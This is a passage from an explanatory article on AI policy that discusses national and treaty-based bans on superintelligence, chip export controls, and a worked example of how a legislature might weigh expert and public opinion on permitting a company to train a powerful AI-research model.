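Sobel's bill would create offences only for work done in Britain. A project would count if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place there, so the bill might still cover Google DeepMind if it designed a model in London and trained it in Iowa. It would not cover a laboratory that did everything in Texas or Shenzhen. Britain could forbid anyone from running the finished system in Britain, but that wouldn't protect the country from cyberattacks the system launched from elsewhere.

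A country that supplies something developers need has more influence, but only if its administration wants to use it. The United States can restrict the sale of Nvidia's chips, and on November 16 its Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries. But the same department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, according to Lau and colleagues. None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted deliveries of the H200, the model involved.

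Treaties could reach further, and both bans would require their governments to pursue one. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, wants a coalition of powerful countries to ban superintelligence at home and deter others from building it. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he proposes using the West's control over chips to check that others comply. Browne thinks every government should be able to agree in principle, because none gains from a technology that nobody can control. But a government that thinks the danger of losing control is small may prefer to race, as in the stag-hunt argument.

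A national ban can still be worthwhile without a treaty. American companies lead the field, so an American ban would stop or delay the laboratories most likely to build superintelligence soon. A British ban would have less direct effect, but Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and could ask other members to adopt a rule it had already accepted.

### Should the company train the model?

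Suppose an American company asks permission to train a model that would be much better at AI research than any existing one. A panel of 21 specialists studies the plan. Twelve consider the risk acceptable and nine don't, and their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe run from 0.1% to 5%. Among voters, 60% oppose the training, 30% support it and 10% are undecided.

| Who has the last word | Result |
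|---|---|
| Experts | The company trains the model if a simple majority is enough, but not if the panel needs two-thirds |
| The public | No training |
| Either can block | No training |
| The legislature sets a limit of 1% and experts apply it | It depends on which estimates count |
| The legislature, after hearing both | It could go either way |

Because the experts are split, nobody can honestly reassure the voters about the danger. The voters may be wrong about it, but their view still matters. A legislature should therefore refuse at first, because it can permit the training later but may not be able to contain the model once it exists. The company would then have to change enough minds to overturn the refusal.

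The legislature should next find out why people disagree. If the nine specialists doubt a particular safeguard, the company could test it on smaller models and return with the results. Voters may have different objections. Those who fear for their jobs might accept the plan if the law guaranteed them a share of the gains, while those who fear extinction would need better evidence on safety. Some will think that no company should have this much power, and neither money nor test results would address that objection. If legislators decide to overrule these voters, they should do it in a recorded vote and give their reasons.

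A foreign rival complicates the choice. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 2% if the company trains now and 1% if it waits a year for better safeguards. During that year, a rival with weaker safeguards might get there first, with a 4% risk. If r is the probability of that happening, the risk from waiting is

$$(1-r)\times 1\% + r\times 4\% = 1\% + 3r\%.$$

Waiting is safer when r is below one-third. The calculation leans toward going first, because it assumes that the rival would never run its own risk if the American company went first. If the rival would train its model anyway, going first would add the company's 2% risk without removing the rival's 4%. Before citing foreign competition to overrule the public, legislators should ask how close the rival is and what winning would prevent.

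If they approve the training, they could license it in stages. The company would have to stop at agreed points, let outside evaluators test the unfinished model, and get permission to continue. Each permission would expire unless the regulator renewed it, so the project would stop if the panel could not agree.
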